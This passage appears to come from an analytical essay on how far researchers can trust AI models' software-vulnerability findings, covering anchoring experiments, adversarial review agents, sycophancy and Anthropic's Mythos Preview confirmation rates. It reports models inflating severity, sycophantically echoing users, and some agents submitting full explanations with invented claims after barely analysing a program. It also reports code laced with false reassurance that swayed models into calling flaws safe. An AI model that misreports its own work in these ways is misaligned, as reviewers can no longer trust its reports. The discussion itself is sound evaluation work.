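A check can only test findings that someone has proposed. JKU argues that if agents miss real vulnerabilities, defenders are no worse off than before. That would be true if people kept searching as hard as they did without the agents. But the experiments with mammography readers and code reviewers suggest that people are more likely to miss whatever a tool leaves out. A list of ten proven flaws could make this worse, because nothing on it gives the reader reason to doubt.

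Real flaws can also fail a check or never reach one, and a failed attempt at a proof is evidence only about the inputs that someone tried. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day bug hunt in which teams of agents proposed flaws and tried to refute them. One candidate was an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library. The reviewing agents unanimously rejected it because the smallest known trigger was a 174-megabyte file that an attacker could not plausibly deliver. An agent with a different task then found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw is now publicly listed as CVE-2026-41254.

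A crash also doesn't show that an attacker can cause it. A short program that calls `store` directly with 100 bytes will probably crash, but this shows only that the copy is unchecked, which the researcher could already see. She still has to find out whether a packet from outside can reach the copy. Cloudflare gives this question to separate agents, which trace whether an attacker's input can reach each confirmed flaw in a shared library through the programs that use it. The company calls this the most important stage.

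Severity also remains a matter of judgment. In Agarwal's hunt, agents told to challenge the severity scores lowered eight of the nine that Agarwal measured. The original scores may have been inflated, but the instructions also pushed the agents toward lower scores, and no experiment could show which scores were right.

The hardest cases depend on what the software is meant to do. Many home storage devices deliberately let their owner read any file, so an agent that retrieves a planted string from one may have found a feature rather than a flaw. With the invented `read_record`, a test can show that one user obtained another's medical file, but only someone who knows the rules can say whether that user was the patient's doctor. Dolan-Gavitt lists flaws of this kind among those that are hard to check automatically.

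XBOW found a partial answer when it tested Redmine, a project-management program. People planted flags by hand in places that should have been private, and an agent found a way around the program's access controls. Somebody still had to decide what should be private, but they did so before the model reported anything, so its report could not have anchored them. This method seems worth using more widely where confidentiality is at stake.

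### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

When no test can settle a claim, the most familiar safeguard is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before they follow an AI. They recruited 199 lay people online to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the advice.

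When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice right away followed it 64% of the time. With the three designs that made people think, this fell to 48%. The share who identified the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI reached 49% on the same questions. The designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

Across all questions, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, people did about equally well with and without the extra step, so it must have made them somewhat less accurate when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the designs people liked least tended to protect them best, which suggests people may not choose the most protective designs voluntarily. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than simply waiting.

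*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) ran the test on 19 veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience. They looked for 33 possible problems in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

When the AI reported a problem, radiologists who saw its findings from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The difference came almost entirely from problems that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical problems, the figures were 67% and 65%. This is some evidence that expertise protects, since these experts seem to have guarded against the AI's influence where mistakes would matter most.

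Answering first reduced agreement with right and wrong advice alike. On the problems that radiologists usually agree about, accuracy was as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's findings from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first raised accuracy by four points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. The margins of error are wide, so the true break-even point could be quite different, but the pattern matches the one in the meal experiment.

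The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the extra step to take longer, but it did not. The procedure may have anchored the radiologists to their own first answers instead of the AI's. A vulnerability researcher whose written verdict on `store` differs from the model's can run a test rather than stick to her first answer. Testing is most likely to be worth the effort where the two verdicts disagree.

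### Changing what the model is told

If a researcher keeps her view out of the question, the model can't echo it. The evidence that this helps comes from models rather than people. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites earlier work in which models were more sycophantic when users made a statement than when they asked a question, and more so again when users expressed a conviction.

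Telling the model to be objective is a much weaker measure. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) added the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" to questions that contained a leading remark. The instruction reduced the remark's effect in some models, left it largely unchanged in others and increased it in a few. The Claude models responded best, but the remarks still partly swayed them.

The same approach failed on code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar and colleagues surrounded vulnerable functions with false reassurance: a respected maintainer's email address, a note that approving safe code prevents delays, and a list of security checks the code had supposedly passed. They then warned the models that such material might be misleading. The table gives the share of previously detected flaws that each model now labeled safe.

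| | No warning | Strong warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 25% |

The warning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal but seems to have made Claude worse, so leaving out the reassuring material is more dependable. Some context does improve the search, however. Cloudflare got better findings when it named a function, a type of flaw and the point where untrusted data enters. A reasonable compromise is to give the model facts about how the system fits together and withhold anyone's verdict on whether it is safe.

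Another approach is to make the model gather evidence before it reaches a verdict, as Fahad and colleagues did in their study of code smells. Their revised prompt labelled the user's opinion as an unverified claim, had the model work through a checklist of features in the code, and based the rating on how many it found. The share of verdicts that differed from those under the neutral prompt fell from 38–73% with the leading prompts to 12–46% with the revised one. Llama 3.1 had found only 4% of the overlong methods when told that a static analyser had passed the code, but it found 56% with the revised prompt.

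That is a large recovery, but its cause is unclear because the prompt changed several things at once. When the user merely insisted that the code followed good design principles, Llama did slightly better on overlong methods without the new prompt. The study had no human participants, but a list of specific features may help people because it is easier to check against the code than a verdict.

Starting a fresh session helps less than its popularity suggests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The scores below, out of 100%, combine the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct.

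| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| One review in the session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| A second review in that same session | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat reviewing a second time in the old one. Its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be due to chance. The paper's first version reported that lead as significant, but Song later excluded one set of results whose origin could not be confirmed. A researcher who wants a second opinion should therefore open a new session rather than ask again in the old one, but she shouldn't expect much from either, since even the fresh reviews found only 27% of the errors.

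In Batista and Griffiths' number task, random examples worked better than counterexamples. For the claim that the callers validate `n`, this suggests asking the model for every caller rather than for one that doesn't validate it. A decompiler can usually list the direct callers without a model, so the researcher can compare that list with the model's answer.

### Setting one model against another

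Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It found that models asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, often hedged with words such as "potentially". The company deliberately lets its first agents over-report. A second agent, which uses a different prompt and model and can't report findings of its own, then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding.

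Cloudflare writes that having a second agent, on a different model, dispute the first agent's findings works far better than telling one agent to be careful, and that it catches much of the noise the first agent would miss when checking its own work. The company has real experience at scale, but its account includes no controlled comparison. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings the second agent rejected or how many of those were real. Readers also can't tell whether the disagreement, the different model or the extra pass made the difference.

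*TitanCA* (2026) describes a similar system, a mock court in which one agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, a third summarises the exchange and a fourth gives the verdict. The more readily the judge agrees, the less informative its verdict is. Agarwal cites research in which models acting as judges accepted 96% of correct answers but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Approval from such a judge has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3, which in the base-rate example would raise the share of real findings from 15% to no more than 19%.

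Telling a model to refute findings counteracts this agreeableness, but can also make it reject valid findings. Agarwal's agents rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates. That rate shows they were willing to reject findings, but not how often they were right, because nobody investigated all the rejected candidates. One person ran the whole campaign and changed the procedure along the way, without testing what each part contributed.

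The campaign's worst mistake concerned OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents worked on it, and all ten dedicated reviewers confirmed a reported flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the library responded to altered ones. A fresh instance of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The attack could work only if the library's responses differed, but they were identical, so there was no flaw. All the reviewers had made the same wrong assumption about what happens to an altered message.

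Agreement among many copies of a model is therefore weak evidence, since they tend to share their mistakes. Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Agarwal cites a finding that when two language models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A critic model from another company caught about five false findings that had survived the earlier reviews. But no critic reversed the agents' unanimous rejection of the real flaw in lcms2. A person had to override them, which Agarwal lists among the tasks that still need human judgment.

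## The costs of deference and distrust when the model is usually right

Most of these safeguards are meant to stop researchers from accepting false findings, but they can also make people reject real ones, as Agarwal's agents did with the flaw in lcms2. When most findings are false, a strict reviewer has few real ones to reject by mistake. Ptacek argues that the new models mostly find real flaws, and Anthropic has since published figures that allow a partial test of his claim.

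### What the 94.2% measures

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview and its other Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. In May, the firms had confirmed 1,726 of 1,900, or 90.8%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the firms confirmed about 96% of the findings they reviewed between May and November.

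The firms reproduce each issue rather than relying only on a fluent report. Human testers raise false alarms too. Cloudflare's team considers Mythos Preview's false positive rate better than that of human testers, according to Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with the model.

But 94.2% is not the chance that any given answer from a model is right, because the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates Claude models had produced, and Anthropic did not choose that sixth at random. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe having another agent check whether each report was "real and interesting" and sending the most severe bugs to human reviewers.

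The agents could also run the software. Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, which a tool called AddressSanitizer can detect while a program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were real. AddressSanitizer can't detect the missing permission check in `read_record`, so a model may well be less accurate when it reports bugs of that kind.

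Anthropic also counts a finding as valid if the bug is real but the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Many researchers would call some of these false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms may have made mistakes too. The true rate would be about 88% if they accepted half of the false findings they saw and rejected no real ones, and about 99% if they accepted 20% of the false findings and rejected 5% of the real ones.

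Accuracy on a single project can also differ from the average. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced five findings when it examined curl: three false positives, one bug with no security impact, and one real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a count of 6,376, but curl has been heavily examined, and a researcher working on similar code should probably expect fewer of her model's findings to be real.

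Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also doubts the overall rate because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, because maintainers take time to fix flaws and a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first.

The most important limit for `store` is that the firms reviewed only code that a model had flagged. Their figures can support taking a model's warnings seriously, but not skipping a function because the model left it off the list or called it safe.

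### Severity is less certain

Reviewers initially seemed to agree with the model about severity as well. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had given the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports, and a rating within one level in 98%. By May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them valid but confirmed only 62.4% of them as high or critical, so they lowered almost a third of the valid findings to medium or low.

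The November dashboard includes a comparison of 1,868 ratings.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms agreed | Firms rated lower | Firms rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 56% | 44% | – |
| High | 1,128 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Medium | 404 | 91% | less than 1% | 9% |
| Low | 34 | 79% | – | 21% |

The firms agreed exactly with 88% of the ratings overall, but they lowered 132 of the 302 "critical" ratings. The overall figure mostly reflects the large "high" group.

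The table also shows that firms kept 96% of Claude's high and critical ratings at one of those two levels, compared with 69% of the valid findings in May. Claude may have become better at rating severity, but a simpler explanation is that the table covers only the disclosure ledger, which lists findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The company prioritises severe findings, so if a firm lowers one from high to low, Anthropic has less reason to report it soon, and the disagreement may never appear in the table.

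Anchoring could also inflate the agreement. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude's rating goes on the report "before any external review", but the company doesn't say whether the firms see it before choosing their own. Its May update describes the firms as re-assessing severity, which suggests they might. Even a made-up score swayed the students who rated code in Wyrich and colleagues' experiment, and a capable model's rating deserves more weight than a made-up one.

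Maintainers agree with Claude much less. Garrity found that, of the findings both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. This gap would make sense if the firms had anchored on Claude's ratings and the maintainers had not. But maintainers also know how people use their software, and some may prefer not to publish a critical flaw in it. In his earlier *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), Garrity complains that Anthropic doesn't publish the individual judgments behind each rating, such as how easily an attacker could trigger the flaw. Without them, outsiders can't tell where the assessors disagree. Anthropic could test for anchoring by hiding Claude's rating from the firms for a random half of the findings.

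XBOW's testers noticed the same tendency. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, calls Mythos Preview a major advance at finding vulnerabilities but writes that it "tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings". XBOW has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a way to check such findings, but the maintainers' ratings also support it. Researchers therefore have better reason to trust a leading model's claim that a flaw exists than its severity score. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice, since under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* it generally defers to the maintainer in disagreements about severity.

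### Agents on the programs from the human study

Doria and colleagues tested nine models on RPC and Secrets, the two programs that 48 reverse engineers had analysed with and without help from GPT-4o-era AI. Each model worked alone and made five attempts at each program. It had the same decompiler but could not run the programs. Each score below is the number of key facts, out of seven, that an explanation contained.

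| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues could statistically rule out that the three strongest models scored more than one point below the top ten people on either program. The models were also much faster, averaging about 11 minutes per program, while the top ten people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

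In the earlier experiment, experts gained little from GPT-4o, so they lost little by ignoring it. Today, however, most of the 48 participants would score higher by copying an explanation from one of the three strongest agents than by writing their own. The top ten would mainly save an hour or so.

The new scores don't show that the agents avoided false claims, since an explanation could earn 6 or 7 points and still describe a buffer overflow that does not exist. The three participants who went along with GPT-4o-era models' claims of such overflows are still relevant, although people may have fewer chances to make that mistake with a current model.

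The comparison has other limits. Both programs are small, and their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. GPT-5.1 graded the explanations, although it agreed with human graders on 94.5% of a sample.

The choice of model also matters a great deal. Seventeen of the 90 standard runs scored zero. In about 12 of those, the agent barely examined the program but still submitted a full explanation with invented claims. All of these came from open-weight models, though Kimi K3, which is also open-weight, did as well as the best models. A reader who saw only the explanation might not notice that the agent had done almost no analysis.

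Even a strong agent leaves a human reviewer little to follow. People kept returning to functions they had already seen. On RPC, repeat visits made up about 86% of the top performers' function views, compared with 8% for the strong agents. The strong agents also never renamed or commented on anything in the decompiler, although they had tools to do so. People's names and comments give a colleague something to check against the code. Without them, an expert reviewing an agent's work may have to reconstruct its reasoning from the final explanation.

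### When careful review adds errors

Suppose a model produces 1,000 findings and 94.2% are real. Someone who accepts them all makes 58 errors. Now suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of the false findings but also rejects 5% of the real ones. She accepts about 12 false findings and rejects about 47 real ones, for a total of 59 errors, so her review changes which mistakes happen without reducing their number.

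In the earlier notation, *r* is the share of the model's findings that are real, *O* is overreliance and *U* is underreliance. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*U* / (1 − *O*) < (1 − *r*) / *r*

When 94.2% of findings are real, the right-hand side is about 0.062, so a reviewer who catches 80% of false findings comes out ahead only if she rejects fewer than 4.9% of real ones. In xclow3n's mature SAML library, one finding in 18 was real, which makes the right-hand side 17. Almost any reviewer who catches some false findings would then come out ahead, however many real ones she rejects.

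Experts in other fields haven't met the stricter standard. A reviewer with the error rates of the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment would make nearly 200 errors in 1,000 findings, instead of 58. The error rates of the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings would still produce about 76. Vulnerability researchers might do better than either group because they can often run the code, but nobody seems to have measured their underreliance.

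The total harm from errors matters more than their number. The table shows that total, counting each less serious error as 1 unit of harm and each more serious one as 10.

| | Number of errors | Cost if rejecting a real flaw is worse | Cost if accepting a false one is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 58 | 58 | 580 |
| Careful review | 59 | 483 | 163 |

A company checking its own product before release will usually be closer to the middle column, because missing a flaw may let an attacker in, while a false finding wastes an engineer's afternoon. A volunteer maintainer receiving reports from strangers has more reason to worry about false ones. Linus Torvalds says AI-assisted reports have made the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

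Torvalds's main complaint there is about duplicates. Different people find the same flaws with the same tools, so many reports are correct but still waste his time. If five other people will report the same flaw, rejecting one correct report does little harm. But attackers can use the same tools, so a flaw that everyone dismisses is more dangerous than it was when only a few experts could have found it.

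The person who accepts a finding may also not be the one who has to deal with the mistake if it is wrong. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without review by an outside firm. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. When they had not, accepting every finding saves Anthropic the work of review and leaves the maintainers to do the checking.

The careful reviewer's judgment is more useful if she doesn't treat it as final. She rejects about 94 of the 1,000 findings. Half of those are false, compared with 6% of all findings, so her doubt is a good reason to investigate a finding but not to discard it. If she builds a proof of concept for each of the 94, she tests fewer than a tenth of the findings and can still catch most of the false ones. A failed proof of concept would not settle every case, but she would no longer discard 47 real flaws based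 on reading alone.

### Why rare mistakes are hard to catch

If 94.2% of the model's findings are real, a researcher would have to check 17 on average to come across a false one. If she checked 20 at random, there would be about a 30% chance that all of them were real. In that case, she could reasonably conclude that the model hardly ever makes mistakes, and she would have had no practice at recognising them.

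She is partly right to relax. Before she looks at a finding, the odds are about 16 to 1 that it is real. A warning sign should convince her that the finding is probably false only if it is more than 16 times as common among false findings as among real ones. A warning sign that would have justified rejecting a report in 2024 may now justify only a closer look.

Romeo and Conti's review suggests, however, that people may relax their vigilance more than the odds of failure justify. The aid in Skitka's flight task seldom failed, but students who had it missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without it did. This fits the idea that people stop watching for rare failures, but Skitka did not compare aids that failed at different rates.

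A more accurate model can reduce total harm even if people become less alert. Suppose 500 of 1,000 findings are false and a reviewer accepts 20% of the false ones. She lets through 100. If only 58 are false but she has become less careful and accepts 60% of them, she lets through about 35. Those 35 may be harder to recognise, since the agents' own tests have already removed many of the obvious ones.

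### Distrust learned from bad reports

Many experts formed their habits when most machine-written reports were worthless. According to Stenberg's figures, cited by the software company HeroDevs, only about 5% of submissions to curl's bug bounty in 2025 described a real vulnerability. A hypothetical reviewer who adapted to this by rejecting 98% of false reports, but who also rejected 30% of real ones, would make about 34 errors on 1,000 reports like curl's. With the same error rates, she would make about 284 errors on 1,000 findings of which 94.2% were real, and nearly all of those errors would be real flaws she had rejected.

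In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer who handles 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all now AI-written, describes this distrust in practice. The maintainer reviews the reports with an agent and repeatedly challenges the agent's conclusions until it writes a long explanation for rejecting the report or, more rarely, makes a convincing case that the flaw is real. Having accepted too much in the past, the maintainer would now "rather push back too hard than let another false positive through".

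That may be the right policy for this inbox, since many of the reports describe behaviour that the software's makers never promised to prevent. But the method relies on the agent giving way when challenged, which is also why pushback is a poor test. The agent will eventually reject a report of a real flaw too, and a long, well-argued rejection will look the same whether or not the flaw is real. The maintainer doesn't describe this happening.

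Using a model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview was better than many of its predecessors at rejecting false positives, but it sometimes rejected real findings too, either because the evidence did not formally meet its criteria or because it applied the written rule more narrowly than XBOW had intended.

### A model's correct finding and an expert's incomplete fix

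Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3, with no agent tools, to find a new flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*). He ran the same prompt 100 times, and o3 reported the flaw in one of those runs, according to Willison's post of the same name. Heelan put the ratio of useful results to noise at about 1 to 50. Distrust would have been easy to justify at that rate, but someone who gave up after a few dozen bad reports could easily have missed a real kernel vulnerability.

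The flaw involved two connections that share an object in memory. One logs off and frees the object while the other is still using it. Timing problems like this are hard to spot because each piece of code can look correct by itself.

Heelan's patch for a related flaw had left the same kind of problem unsolved. In some cases, ksmbd freed the memory holding a user's details but kept a pointer to it, which later code could follow. The patch cleared the pointer, but OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), a record of a later kernel fix, explains that this was not enough, because another thread could use the pointer between the freeing and the clearing. A model that raised this possibility would have improved on the expert's work. The record doesn't mention o3, so it isn't evidence that the model prompted the correction.

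Documented cases of experts wrongly dismissing a model's correct finding are even harder to find. A wrongly rejected report looks like any other rejected report until someone rediscovers the flaw, and by then few people will connect the two. Anthropic's programme may include some wrongly rejected findings. The firms rejected 367 of the findings they reviewed. If, for illustration, they accepted 20% of the false findings and rejected 5% of the real ones, more than 300 of those 367 would be real. Nobody seems to have published a second review of the rejected findings to show how many were real.
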